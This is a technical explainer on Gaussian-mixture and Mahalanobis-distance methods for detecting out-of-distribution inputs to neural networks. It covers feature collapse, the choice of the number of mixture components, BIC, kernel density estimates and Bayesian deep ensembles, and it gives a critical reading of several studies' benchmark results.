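Irregular edges in real clusters are another reason that Gaussians have difficulty detecting novel inputs that closely resemble the training data. Lafon, Rambour and Thome (2024), in *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared one Gaussian per class with the distance to the nearest training features, using a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. On textures and house numbers, which look very different from the training images, FPR@95 was 7.0% for the Gaussians and 16.7% for the nearest-neighbour distance. But on two sets that resemble CIFAR-10, it was 51.8% for the Gaussians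 and 42.3% for the nearest-neighbour distance. They then trained a small network to correct the Gaussian density, which reduced FPR@95 to 47.5% on the similar sets but raised it to 8.7% on the dissimilar ones.

### When features are not Gaussian

The quality of a Mahalanobis detector varies widely between networks with similar accuracy. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compares two vision transformers on NINCO, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet. The more accurate one, at 87.1%, had an FPR@95 of 58.2%, while the other, at 84.5%, had an FPR@95 of 31.3%.

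They traced the difference to the length of the feature vector, √(hᵀh). In high dimensions, vectors drawn from one Gaussian all have nearly the same length. The less accurate transformer's feature lengths roughly fitted this prediction, but the more accurate one's varied much more, both within and between classes. In that network, inputs with short feature vectors got low Mahalanobis distances whether or not they were familiar, so the detector missed many novel ones. Plain black or single-colour images are an extreme case, because they often produce little activity in a network.

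Müller and Hein address this by dividing every feature vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians and before scoring a new input. Across 44 ImageNet networks, this consistently improved detection averaged over five datasets of novel inputs. It also made the assumption that all classes share one covariance more realistic. For the transformer whose detector had performed poorly, a measure of how far each class's variance departs from the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12.

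### Feature collapse

A network can discard what makes an input novel, so that an airplane gets the same features as a cat. This failure is called *feature collapse*, and better scaling can't fix it. Two inputs with the same h have the same q(h), whatever the shape or number of the Gaussians. They also have the same relative Mahalanobis distance, which depends only on h. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) attributes collapse to classifiers discarding much of their input when doing so improves performance on the training distribution.

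The remedy has to come during training. One approach tries to keep distances between features in proportion to distances between inputs:

a‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ b‖x₁ − x₂‖, with a and b positive

The lower limit prevents different inputs from getting the same features, and the upper limit prevents tiny changes in the input from moving the features far. *Spectral normalisation* helps enforce the upper limit by rescaling each weight matrix so that it can't stretch any vector by more than a chosen factor. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) uses it so that even simple Gaussians give a meaningful density.

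The lower limit depends on *residual connections*, which add a block's input to its output, giving x + g(x). *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) combines them with spectral normalisation. If g can multiply distances by at most 0.5, two inputs at a distance of 1 leave the block between 0.5 and 1.5 apart. The guarantee weakens with depth, and after ten such blocks the lower limit is about 0.001. Experiments are therefore the main way to tell whether the method prevents collapse in a deep network.

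In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them pictures of clothing. The feature densities of digits and clothing overlapped for two networks without residual connections, but a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation separated them better. The networks also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of residual connections and spectral normalisation.

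### One network with Gaussians against five networks

With the remedy, one network can detect novel images about as well as a deep ensemble. Mukhoti and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class, each with its own covariance, to the features of a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and averaged the results over 25 runs.

| AUROC | One network, entropy | One network, mixture density | Five networks, entropy |
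|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.944 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.901 |

The ensemble was still the better classifier, with 96.6% accuracy compared with 96.0% for the single network.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports a much larger advantage over an ensemble. The detector takes features from two depths of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, scales them to unit length and fits one Gaussian per class, with a shared covariance. A small network then computes the final score from the Mahalanobis distance, the prediction's entropy and the cosine similarity between the features and the nearest class mean. This network is trained on familiar images, house numbers and random noise.

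| AUROC | House numbers | 50 CIFAR-100 classes | Noise | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, ordinary network | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.856 | 0.679 |
| Five-network ensemble | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 | 0.883 |
| Ray's detector with CenterLoss | 0.916 | 0.896 | 0.998 | 0.937 |
| Ray's detector without CenterLoss | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

*CenterLoss* is a training penalty that pulls each image's features towards the centre of its class. The detector did better without it, although Ray had expected tighter clusters to help. Ray attributes the result to very tight clusters leaving less room between classes and distorting the covariance.

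The evidence that CenterLoss harms detection is weak. Ray trained the version with CenterLoss from five random seeds, and its mean AUROC ranged from 0.921 to 0.945. The version without it ran on only one seed and reached 0.948, barely above the best of those five.

The comparison also gives Ray's detector an advantage over the ensemble, because the detector was trained on house numbers and noise, and two of the three test sets contain different images of the same kinds. Ray scored the ensemble by the variance among its members and didn't report the entropy of its average prediction. On house numbers, this ensemble scored 0.877, far below the 0.977 that Mukhoti and colleagues measured with a larger type of network.

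The CIFAR-100 result is the fairest of the three, because the detector learned from no CIFAR-100 images, and there the lead over the ensemble is 0.030. Learning from house numbers may not have mattered much either. When Ray left them out of the version with CenterLoss, mean AUROC rose slightly, from 0.937 to 0.938. (The text describes this as a decline.)

The results also don't show how much of the gain comes from using two depths. Adding the earlier layer raised mean AUROC from 0.927 to 0.937 on one seed, a difference similar to the variation between seeds. The two Mahalanobis detectors also started from networks of different accuracy, 87.1% for the ordinary network behind the 0.679 result and 93.1% for Ray's best version.

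### Sampling the mixture's parameters

A fitted mixture has one set of means and covariances, but slightly different ones would also fit the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner, 2025) uses this uncertainty to detect unknown objects in laser scans of streets. The network labels every pixel of a scan as one of 19 classes, such as road, car or fence. The novel pixels belong to objects outside those classes, including trash bins and animals.

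Expectation-maximisation fits two Gaussians per class to 32 features while the network learns those features through ordinary classification training. The method then uses the training data to estimate a probability distribution for each mean and variance. For a new scan, it draws 20 sets of means and variances from these distributions, which give 20 slightly different mixtures. Each mixture predicts the class with the highest density, and the entropy of the 20 predictions is the detection score. For instance, if 15 mixtures predict "fence" and five predict "pole", the score is 0.562.

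| Method | AUROC | Familiar pixels flagged when 95% of novel ones are caught |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 0.730 | 76.5% |
| Mixture without sampling, entropy | 0.876 | 48.8% |
| Mixture with 20 samples, entropy of votes | 0.911 | 40.1% |

Most of the improvement over the ensemble came from using the mixture, and sampling added less. All three scores measure uncertainty about the label, so the experiment doesn't show how the density would have performed. If a pixel lies far from every Gaussian but all 20 mixtures choose the same class, the density would be very low even though the entropy of the votes is zero.

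The ensemble often flagged the boundaries between familiar surfaces, such as the edge between a sidewalk and vegetation. The sampled mixtures did this less, but they also gave high scores to some familiar pixels that the network had mislabelled, especially on thin objects such as fences and poles. Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner count these high scores as false alarms, but the scores would help a system that has to withhold wrong labels.

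### Why density can rank errors poorly

Classification errors often occur where two classes overlap. If many cats and dogs in the training data share the same features, the density at those features is high even though the predicted label is close to a guess.

Suppose cats and dogs are equally common and have a single feature, with a mean of −1 for cats and +1 for dogs and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The network labels everything above 0 as a dog.

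| Feature value | Density | Probability of the chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.242 | 0.5 |
| +3 | 0.027 | 0.998 |
| +8 | 0.000000000005 | almost 1 |

Density correctly marks an airplane at +8 as suspect, but maximum probability does not. Among the familiar photographs, however, density gives the wrong order for detecting errors. In this example, density falls steadily as features move away from 0 in either direction, while the probability of the chosen label rises. By density, the photograph at 0 is the least suspect, although its label is no better than a coin toss, and the one at +3 is more suspect, although its label is almost certainly right. The two scores rank familiar photographs in exactly opposite orders. Maximum probability detects errors with an AUROC of 0.80, and density with 0.20.

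Density detects errors better when the classes are well separated. With means of −4 and +4, the rare errors fall near the midpoint, where the density is very low. Real networks lie between these cases. On ImageNet, Krumpl and colleagues found that the distance to the nearest training features ranked errors better than chance but much worse than maximum probability did.

Mukhoti and colleagues saw the same problem with digits that people could read in more than one way. The densities of these ambiguous digits overlapped with those of clear digits, but the entropy of the network's prediction separated the two groups. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) likewise concludes that the Mahalanobis score doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence. Part of its evidence is that a version of the score that ignores class labels detected novel images about as well.

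A mixture with one Gaussian per class can also produce label probabilities, by comparing the classes' weighted densities at h. Mukhoti and colleagues show that these are a poor substitute for the softmax, because the Gaussians that maximise the likelihood of the features generally don't maximise the likelihood of the labels given the features. In their example with 4% of labels wrong, the fitted mixture assigned no uncertainty to a point that the wrong labels had made ambiguous.

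The method therefore uses both scores. It first checks the density and treats the input as novel if the density is low, whatever the softmax probabilities are. Otherwise, it uses the softmax entropy to judge whether the label is ambiguous.

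## What happens to detection as Gaussian components are added?

Adding Gaussians to a mixture often improves detection a little at first. After that, the effect depends on what the Gaussians describe and how many training examples each one has. In one experiment, mixtures of five or ten Gaussians did best, and a mixture of 20 did worse than a single Gaussian. In another, 300 Gaussians per network layer gave the best results on most tests.

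### From one Gaussian to 20

The clearest measurements come from Guille-Escuret and colleagues, who fitted mixtures of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 Gaussians for two ImageNet networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Their detector computes eight existing detection scores for each image, including measures of label confidence and Mahalanobis distances. The mixture models how these scores, rather than raw features, vary together on familiar images. An image can then stand out because its combination of scores is rare, even if each score is ordinary by itself.

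Guille-Escuret and colleagues chose the scores without using novel images. When scores were strongly correlated on familiar images, they kept the ones that detected errors best, which gave each network a different set of eight scores. They then fitted the mixture to the correctly labelled images in a held-out set of 45,000. They excluded mislabelled images because these can have unusual scores despite being familiar.

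Their benchmark, BROAD, covers five kinds of shift: unseen classes, adversarial images, computer-generated images, corrupted photographs, and photographs that show at least two of the known classes. An adversarial image is a photograph with small pixel changes calculated to make a network mislabel it. On images from one attack on the ResNet-50, maximum probability had an AUROC of 0.308, far below the 0.5 expected by chance, while the ten-Gaussian mixture reached 0.892.

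| Number of Gaussians | ResNet-50: errors | ResNet-50: mean over five shifts | Transformer: errors | Transformer: mean over five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7499 | 0.7185 | 0.8241 | 0.8291 |
| 2 | 0.7602 | 0.7308 | 0.8234 | 0.8320 |
| 5 | 0.7713 | 0.7351 | 0.8259 | 0.8361 |
| 10 | 0.7724 | 0.7346 | 0.8261 | 0.8366 |
| 20 | 0.7516 | 0.7144 | 0.8219 | 0.8180 |

Guille-Escuret and colleagues conclude that the number of Gaussians has little effect. That is fair for two to ten Gaussians, but going from ten to 20 lowered the mean AUROC over the five shifts by about 0.02 on both networks, which is more than the gain from one to ten. On the ResNet-50, the mixtures of two, five and ten Gaussians beat the best single detection score, which had a mean AUROC of 0.719, but the mixtures of one and 20 did not. On the transformer, every mixture was well ahead of the best single score, which had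 a mean AUROC of 0.776.

The study gives no error bars, on the grounds that its evaluation has no random element. But a fitted mixture depends on where expectation-maximisation starts and on which familiar images the developer has. The main results also list the transformer's mixture at 0.844, while the comparison above gives 0.837 for the same ten Gaussians, a difference about as large as the gain from one Gaussian to ten. The decline at 20 Gaussians is larger and appears on both networks, so it is harder to dismiss, but establishing its size would require repeated fits.

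Averaging over the shifts also hides which kinds became harder to detect. In the main results for the transformer, AUROC ranged from 0.950 on unseen classes to 0.733 on photographs with several known classes. The mean would fall by 0.019 if AUROC dropped slightly on every kind of shift, or if it dropped by 0.093 on one kind and stayed the same on the others.

### Systems with more Gaussians

*Joint Distribution across Representation Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reports good results with a much larger K. The method fits a separate mixture to the features at each of several layers and counts how often familiar images pass from each Gaussian at one layer to each Gaussian at the next. It treats an image as suspect if its route through the layers is improbable. On networks trained on CIFAR-10, detection performance stayed steady as K grew, and 300 Gaussians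 per layer did best overall in most cases.

The same setting had the worst AUROC on house numbers, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign of too many Gaussians. Part of the problem may be that there are too few training images to estimate how often each transition between layers occurs. Two layers with 300 Gaussians each have 90,000 possible transitions, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

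In some designs, adding Gaussians makes each one easier to estimate. In *Hierarchical Visual Categories Modeling*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes and converted its features into 8,192 numbers called attributes. They divided the attributes into 8, 16 or 32 groups and fitted one Gaussian per group for each class. As the number of groups grew, average AUROC on four novel datasets rose from 0.917 to 0.922 and then 0.927, while FPR@95 fell from 24.4% to 22.0%.

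With 8 groups, each Gaussian covers 1,024 attributes, and with 32 groups it covers 256. The roughly 1,300 training images per class are barely enough for an invertible covariance over 1,024 attributes, but about five times the minimum needed for 256. Better covariance estimates could therefore explain the gain. In an ordinary mixture, every Gaussian covers every attribute, so adding more would make the estimates worse.

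Gaussians can also help by changing what the network learns. In *DS-UI*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2020) trained the image network VGG16 together with K Gaussians per class on CIFAR-10. Training pulls an image's features towards the Gaussians of its own class and pushes them away from those of other classes. They used the maximum probability as the score for detecting errors.

| Gaussians per class | Accuracy | Error-detection AUROC |
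|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 0.913 |
| 2 | 92.1% | 0.911 |
| 4 | 92.2% | 0.920 |
| 8 | 92.6% | 0.935 |

The standard deviation of AUROC over five runs was at most 0.004, so the gain at eight is well established. But the gain depended on how Xie and colleagues trained the network. When they removed the push away from other classes, eight Gaussians per class reached an AUROC of only 0.914, about the same as one Gaussian with the full method. They used eight in their other experiments and didn't report results for more than eight, so the best K could be higher.

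*GEM* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies a Gaussian mixture to agents that operate phones, computers and web browsers. The aim is to stop an agent from acting on an instruction or screen unlike those in its training data. The method measures the distance of each input's features from the centre of the training data and fits a one-dimensional mixture to these distances. It accepts an input if its distance is within three standard deviations of any Gaussian's mean.

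This detector uses a statistical criterion to choose K, up to a maximum set by the developer. Wu and colleagues varied the maximum from 1 to 15 and found that raising it beyond a certain point hardly changed performance. This is expected, because the detector stays the same once the maximum exceeds the number that the criterion selects. The experiment doesn't show how well a detector with 15 Gaussians would work if the criterion selected five. The method can miss a novel input that lies in an unusual direction but at an ordinary distance from the centre.

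The components in *GEM-FI* (Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò, 2026) are three output heads on one network, not Gaussians over features. Each head predicts a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible label probabilities. A separate Gaussian mixture reduces the heads' confidence where training data are scarce.

When the number of heads rose from one to three, the AUROC of maximum probability fell from 0.948 to 0.931 on house numbers and from 0.873 to 0.840 on CIFAR-100. The full method reached 0.937 and 0.881, but it also trains on synthetic outliers and penalises reliance on heads with unstable predictions. The training loss also changed with the number of heads, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of adding heads.

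| Study | What one component models | Number compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guille-Escuret and colleagues | A cluster of images in eight detection scores | 1 to 20 | Best at 5 or 10; 20 worse than 1 |
| Xu and colleagues | A cluster of images in one layer's features | Up to 300 per layer | 300 best in most cases, worst on house numbers |
| Li and colleagues | One group of attributes for one class | 8 to 32 per class | Best at 32 |
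| Xie and colleagues | Part of one class's features | 1 to 8 per class | Best at 8, for errors |
| Wu and colleagues | A range of distances from the centre | Maximum of 1 to 15 | Flat beyond a certain maximum |
| Mohammed and colleagues | One head's distribution over label probabilities | 1 and 3 heads | Worse with 3 heads alone; mixed with the full method |

These results don't establish one best number of components. Eight Gaussians per class makes 80 in total for CIFAR-10, while the mixture over detection scores uses ten Gaussians for all 1,000 ImageNet classes together.

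### Fewer examples for each Gaussian

A Gaussian over d features has d numbers in its mean and d(d + 1)/2 in its covariance. With 512 features, it has 512 + 131,328 = 131,840 parameters. Suppose a developer fits 100 such Gaussians to 50,000 images, and each Gaussian gets 500 of them. Those 500 images vary around their mean in at most 499 directions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 13 of the 512 directions. The covariance then has no inverse, and the Mahalanobis distance is undefined.

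The fractional shares in expectation-maximisation can make the covariance technically invertible. But with many features, most of these shares are close to zero, so the estimated variance is still tiny in some directions. A negligible difference in one of those directions can then produce a very large distance.

Detection suffers even when each Gaussian has enough images for an invertible covariance. Suppose the images assigned to a Gaussian really do follow one, with a variance of 1 in every direction. Novel inputs have the same spread, but their centre lies δ standard deviations away in a random direction. With n images and d features, both large and n greater than d, random matrix theory gives approximately

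AUROC = Φ(δ²√(1 − d/n) / (2√(d + δ²)))

Estimating the covariance lowers AUROC. If the covariance were known exactly, 1 would replace the square root of 1 − d/n, and AUROC would be 0.909 for 512 features and a shift of eight standard deviations.

| Images per Gaussian | Estimated variances (true value 1) | Mean squared distance, new familiar image | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 517 | 0.908 |
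| 5,000 | 0.46 to 1.74 | 571 | 0.897 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 to 2.94 | 1,054 | 0.824 |
| 500 | 0 to 4.05 | undefined | undefined |

The images used for fitting have a mean squared distance of about 512 in each of the first three rows. With 1,000 images per Gaussian, a new familiar image therefore has about twice the squared distance of a training image, so a threshold set on the training images would flag nearly every new familiar image. Setting the threshold on held-back images fixes this but does not restore AUROC, because the fit has underestimated the variance in some directions by chance. These directions account for most of the distance, whether or not novel inputs differ from familiar ones in them.

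Adding Gaussians helps only if they fit the shape of the data better by enough to outweigh this loss. The benefit can be large when a class has separate clusters, as with the long-haired and short-haired cats. Once each cluster has its own Gaussian, adding more leaves fewer images to estimate each covariance and improves the fit little.

Covariances over many features can also cause numerical problems. The density formula contains the determinant |S|, which for independent features is the product of their variances. If 256 features each had a variance of 100, the determinant would be 10⁵¹², beyond the limit of about 10³⁰⁸ for ordinary double-precision numbers. Li and colleagues ran into this kind of overflow and used Mahalanobis distances without the determinant.

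Summing the logarithms of the variances avoids the overflow and keeps the determinant, which matters when Gaussians have different spreads. A very wide Gaussian gives small distances even to inputs far from any training data. For example, an input 10 units from the centre of a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 has a distance of only 1. The determinant offsets this by lowering the density of wide Gaussians.

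### Collapsed Gaussians and outliers

Expectation-maximisation fits a mixture by raising the likelihood of the training data, which can happen in ways that are useless for detection. Suppose one Gaussian covers all the training images and a second is centred exactly on a single image. The second can shrink without making the other images much less likely, because the first still covers them. Once the second is very narrow, each halving of its standard deviation in one dimension adds about ln 2, or 0.69, to the total log-likelihood, so the likelihood grows without limit as that standard deviation approaches zero.

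With many features, a Gaussian can cause this problem without shrinking to a point. If a few images lie in a thin sheet, with almost no variance in some directions, the covariance is close to singular and the fit gives those images an extremely high density. Adding a small constant to every variance keeps the likelihood finite. But the Gaussian may still describe an accidental group of images, and new familiar images are unlikely to fall inside it.

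An added Gaussian may also fit outliers in the training data. Suppose a single feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in 98% of familiar photographs. The other 2% come from a faulty camera, and in these the feature has a mean of 10 and the same standard deviation. One Gaussian fitted to all the photographs has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 2.96. Two Gaussians can describe the groups separately.

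| Feature value | Density, one Gaussian | Density, two Gaussians |
|---|---|---|
| 3, the edge of the main group | 0.062 | 0.004 |
| 10, the centre of the faulty photographs | 0.00000002 | 0.008 |

The two-Gaussian mixture fits the training data better, but it makes a photograph with a feature value of 10 less suspect than one with a value of 3. If an airplane also has a value of 10, the mixture accepts it, although the single Gaussian would flag it. Excluding misclassified images from the fit, as Guille-Escuret and colleagues did, removes one source of such outliers.

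They didn't test why 20 Gaussians did worse than ten. Some Gaussians may have settled on small, unusual groups of images, which is a more plausible explanation than an overall shortage of data. The ResNet-50 labels about 74% of familiar images correctly, which leaves about 33,000 of the 45,000 for fitting, or an average of about 1,700 for each of the 20 Gaussians. A Gaussian with a full covariance over eight scores has only 44 parameters, so estimation errors would hardly affect AUROC if the images were evenly divided, but they may be divided very unevenly. The fit may also have started from a poor point. Inspecting the weight and smallest variance of each Gaussian, and repeating the fit from several starts, would help to distinguish these causes.

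### One Gaussian for every training example

A very large K doesn't have to fail. In the extreme case, a developer places one Gaussian on every training example, gives them all equal weight and fixes their standard deviation at the same value b in every direction:

q(h) = (1/n) Σ N(h; hᵢ, b²I), summed over the n training examples

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This mixture is called a *kernel density estimate*. It has one Gaussian per example, but each Gaussian's mean is its example, so b is the only number left to choose. No covariance can become singular, because none is estimated from the data.

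The choice of b now has much of the effect that the choice of K has in an ordinary mixture. Suppose the training examples have feature values of −5, −4, −3, 3, 4 and 5. With b = 1, the density is 0.147 at 4 and 0.0015 at 0, so an input at the midpoint, where there are no training examples, is clearly suspect. With b = 10, the six Gaussians merge into one broad hump. The density is then 0.034 at 4 and 0.037 at 0, so the midpoint again looks more familiar than the training examples.

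As b grows further, the score ranks inputs by their distance from the overall mean, as a single Gaussian with equal spread in every direction would. As b shrinks towards zero, the nearest training example dominates the sum, so the score ranks inputs by the distance to their nearest example. Scoring by nearest-neighbour distance, which detected novel images well in several experiments, is therefore nearly the same as using a mixture with one very narrow Gaussian per training image.

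A developer can choose b by calculating the density at each training example from only the other examples, then picking the b that gives the highest average log density. If each example were included in its own calculation, b = 0 would always score highest, for the same reason that a free Gaussian collapses onto a single image.

A kernel density estimate also has drawbacks. For 50,000 images with 512 features each, it stores 25.6 million numbers, about twice as many as 100 Gaussians with full covariances, and compares each new input with every stored image. It also uses the same kernel width in every direction unless the developer rescales the features first, so it can miss an input that is unusual only in a direction where familiar images hardly vary.

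### Choosing K without novel examples

A developer rarely knows what novel inputs a system will meet, and tuning K on one kind may make the detector worse on another. The alternative is to choose K using only familiar data. The likelihood of the training data is no guide by itself, because a larger mixture can always reach at least the same likelihood as a smaller one. The *Bayesian information criterion*, or BIC, adds a penalty for each parameter:

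BIC = −2 ln L + p ln n

where L is the likelihood of the training data, p is the number of parameters and n is the number of examples. The developer fits mixtures of several sizes and keeps the one with the lowest BIC.

The type of covariance strongly affects how much another Gaussian must improve the fit before BIC favors adding it. The table shows the required increase in average log density for 50,000 training images with 512 features each. A diagonal covariance records the variance of each feature but assumes the features are uncorrelated within a Gaussian.

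| Covariance | Parameters added, including the weight | Required rise in average log density |
|---|---|---|
| Full, separate for each Gaussian | 131,841 | 14.3 |
| Diagonal, separate for each Gaussian | 1,025 | 0.11 |
| Shared by all Gaussians | 513 | 0.06 |

A mixture would achieve the required rise of 14.3 if it could halve its standard deviation in 21 of the 512 directions without fitting the images less well. BIC will therefore usually choose few Gaussians when each has a full covariance over raw features. With only eight detection scores and about 33,000 images, the required rise is 0.007, so BIC may choose many more.

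Wu and colleagues used BIC to choose K, the number of Gaussians in their one-dimensional mixture. Their printed formula has a penalty of ln n per Gaussian, but each Gaussian adds three parameters (a mean, a variance and a weight), so the standard penalty would be about three times as large. The printed formula therefore tends to select more Gaussians than standard BIC would.

In *Better than Average*, Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026) also used BIC to choose K, using familiar images kept separate from the test images. They worked on segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image and gives each pixel an uncertainty. Their mixture describes several summaries of these uncertainties, such as their average and how much of the uncertainty lies along edges. The best single summary varied across ten datasets, while the mixture performed more consistently.

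A mixture can have a good BIC because it describes familiar data well, but that doesn't guarantee good detection. In the example of the faulty camera, two Gaussians would have a better BIC than one for any reasonably large training set, even though the second prevents the airplane from being detected. A direct check on overfitting is to fit the mixtures to part of the familiar data and compare their average log density on the rest. A Gaussian that has collapsed onto a few training images doesn't raise the average on the held-back images, but one that fits a recurring type of outlier still does.

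A developer can use a *Dirichlet-process prior* instead of comparing separate fits. This prior allows an unlimited number of Gaussians but tends to put most of the weight on a few. It divides the weight like a stick of length 1. The first Gaussian gets a random fraction of the stick, the second gets a random fraction of what remains, and so on. The setting α controls how small the fractions tend to be. For 50,000 examples, the expected number of occupied Gaussians under the prior is about 11 when α = 1 and about 86 when α = 10. Fitting the data can then raise or lower this number.

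In practice, the developer also sets a maximum, and the fit gives the unneeded Gaussians weights close to zero. Xu and colleagues found that this version did well in every case they tested, and they recommend it as the default for their method. It still needs enough examples to estimate the covariance of each Gaussian that remains in use.

Sharing one covariance among all the Gaussians, as the standard Mahalanobis detector does, addresses that problem but works badly if some clusters are much wider than others. *Shrinkage* is a compromise that keeps separate covariances but pulls each one towards a simpler matrix:

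S′ = (1 − a)S + atI

where t is the average variance over all the features and a is between 0 and 1. In the example with 1,000 images per Gaussian, the estimated variances ranged from 0.08 to 2.94. With a = 0.5 and t = 1, they range from 0.54 to 1.97. With 500 images, the variances of zero become 0.5, so the covariance is invertible again. The drawback is that shrinkage also enlarges variances that really are small, and an input that is unusual only in those directions becomes harder to detect. Held-back familiar images can be used to choose a.

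Guille-Escuret and colleagues chose the number of Gaussians, K, by how well it detected errors on familiar images, which led to ten for both networks. Ten also detected shifts best on the transformer, and on the ResNet-50 it was only 0.0005 behind five. Across the five values of K, error-detection AUROC and mean shift-detection AUROC correlated at 0.94 on the ResNet-50 and 0.92 on the transformer. On the transformer, however, error-detection AUROC differed by only 0.004 between the best and worst K, so a different sample of familiar images might have led to a different choice.

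The method probably worked because several of the eight scores measure label confidence, which makes the mixture sensitive to errors. But the density of a mixture over raw features can detect novel inputs well and still rank errors poorly, as in the example of overlapping cats and dogs. Choosing K by error detection could then favour a mixture that describes the familiar data badly. The likelihood of held-back familiar images is a safer criterion for such mixtures.

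## Does it help to combine networks with Gaussian components?

A developer can add Gaussians to a deep ensemble in three places. Gaussians around each network's weights represent other networks that would fit the training data about as well. Gaussians on each network's numerical output describe noise in the predicted quantity, and Gaussians over each network's features describe where the training data lie.

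Gaussians around the weights clearly help when the ensemble has only one or two networks. A large comparison found that in ensembles of ten or more networks, they improved the detection of novel inputs only slightly and usually made predictions on familiar inputs worse.

### A Gaussian around each trained network

Training gives one setting of a network's weights, but nearby settings often fit the training data almost as well. SWAG, the method that Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) proposed in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, uses the path of training to find them. After ordinary training, the developer continues for a while, usually at a constant learning rate, and saves the weights at regular intervals. The average of the saved weights becomes the mean of a Gaussian. Its covariance is

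S = ½(variance of each weight + covariance of the last R saved sets of weights)

where the first term is a diagonal matrix. A full covariance would be far too large, since a network with a million weights would need about 500 billion entries. To make a prediction, the developer draws several sets of weights from the Gaussian, runs the input through each resulting network and averages the probabilities.

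*MultiSWAG*, from Wilson and Izmailov's *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020), fits a Gaussian over the weights of each of M separately trained networks. The result is a mixture of M Gaussians, so K = M.

A *Laplace approximation* fits a Gaussian using the curvature of the loss instead of the training path. Its covariance is the inverse of the curvature matrix, so the Gaussian is wide where the loss is flat and narrow where the loss rises steeply as a weight changes. A steep rise means that the data determine that weight closely. Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues (2021), in *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, fit one such Gaussian to the last layer of each network and leave the other layers fixed.

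The last layer is linear, so Gaussian weights give Gaussian logits. If the logit for class c has mean m(c) and variance v(c), a standard approximation replaces sampling with a rescaled logit:

z(c) = m(c) / √(1 + πv(c)/8)

The softmax then turns these logits into probabilities, which the method averages over the networks. Suppose two classes have logits with means of 4 and 0 and a variance of 8 each. The ordinary network gives the first class a probability of 0.982, and the corrected one gives it 0.877. If an unusual input doubles every feature, the means double and the variances quadruple. The ordinary probability then rises to 0.9997, but the corrected one rises only to 0.898. The corrected probability cannot exceed 0.905, however large the features get.

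### More networks or more samples?

MultiSWAG has two numbers to choose, the number of networks M and the number of samples S drawn around each. Suppose a prediction varies between networks with variance B, and between samples around the same network with variance W. Then

variance of the average = B/M + W/(MS)

With B = 4 and W = 1, averaging 200 samples around one network leaves a variance of 4.005, while averaging one sample from each of ten networks leaves 0.5. Drawing 20 samples around each of the ten reduces the variance only to 0.405. Samples around one network share its peculiarities, so drawing more of them can't replace adding networks.

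A plain ensemble uses one fixed setting per network, so it has no sampling noise. Adding samples is therefore worthwhile only if the average prediction around that setting is better than the prediction at the setting.

The methods also need different amounts of computation and storage. Each SWAG sample is a complete network, so ten networks with 30 samples each need 300 passes per input instead of ten. The developer also has to store multiple sets of weights for each network, often 100. A last-layer Laplace approximation runs each network only once and adds a small calculation at the end.

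### What the Gaussians add to detection

Eschenhagen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured detection on three sets of novel images.

| AUROC | House numbers | LSUN scenes | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.917 | 0.943 | 0.900 |
| One network, Laplace | 0.936 | 0.954 | 0.908 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.954 | 0.960 | 0.913 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.911 |
| Mixture of Laplace approximations | 0.962 | 0.969 | 0.920 |

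Using an ensemble instead of one network helped more than putting a Gaussian around one network, and the Laplace mixture did better than both. Compared with the plain ensemble, the Laplace mixture lowered average confidence from 62.8% to 52.3% on house numbers, but only from 96.1% to 93.8% on familiar images. MultiSWAG did about as well as the plain ensemble.

### Better on novel inputs, worse on familiar ones

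In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested how the benefit changes with the number of networks. They trained 30 networks for each of five combinations of task and architecture. Three of the combinations involved classifying CIFAR images, one classifying the sentiment of sentences, and one predicting a property of molecules. From each pool of 30 networks, they formed 30 random ensembles of each size (2, 5, 10 and 20 networks).

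They compared plain ensembles with ensembles of *Bayesian* networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights. Each Bayesian ensemble split 200 samples equally among its networks, so two networks got 100 each and 20 networks got ten each. The CIFAR-100 results show the pattern on familiar images.

| Networks | Log loss, plain | Log loss, MultiSWAG | Log loss, Laplace mixture | Calibration error, plain | Calibration error, MultiSWAG |
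|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 | 0.960 | 0.997 | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.863 | 0.884 | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 3.4% | 6.3% |
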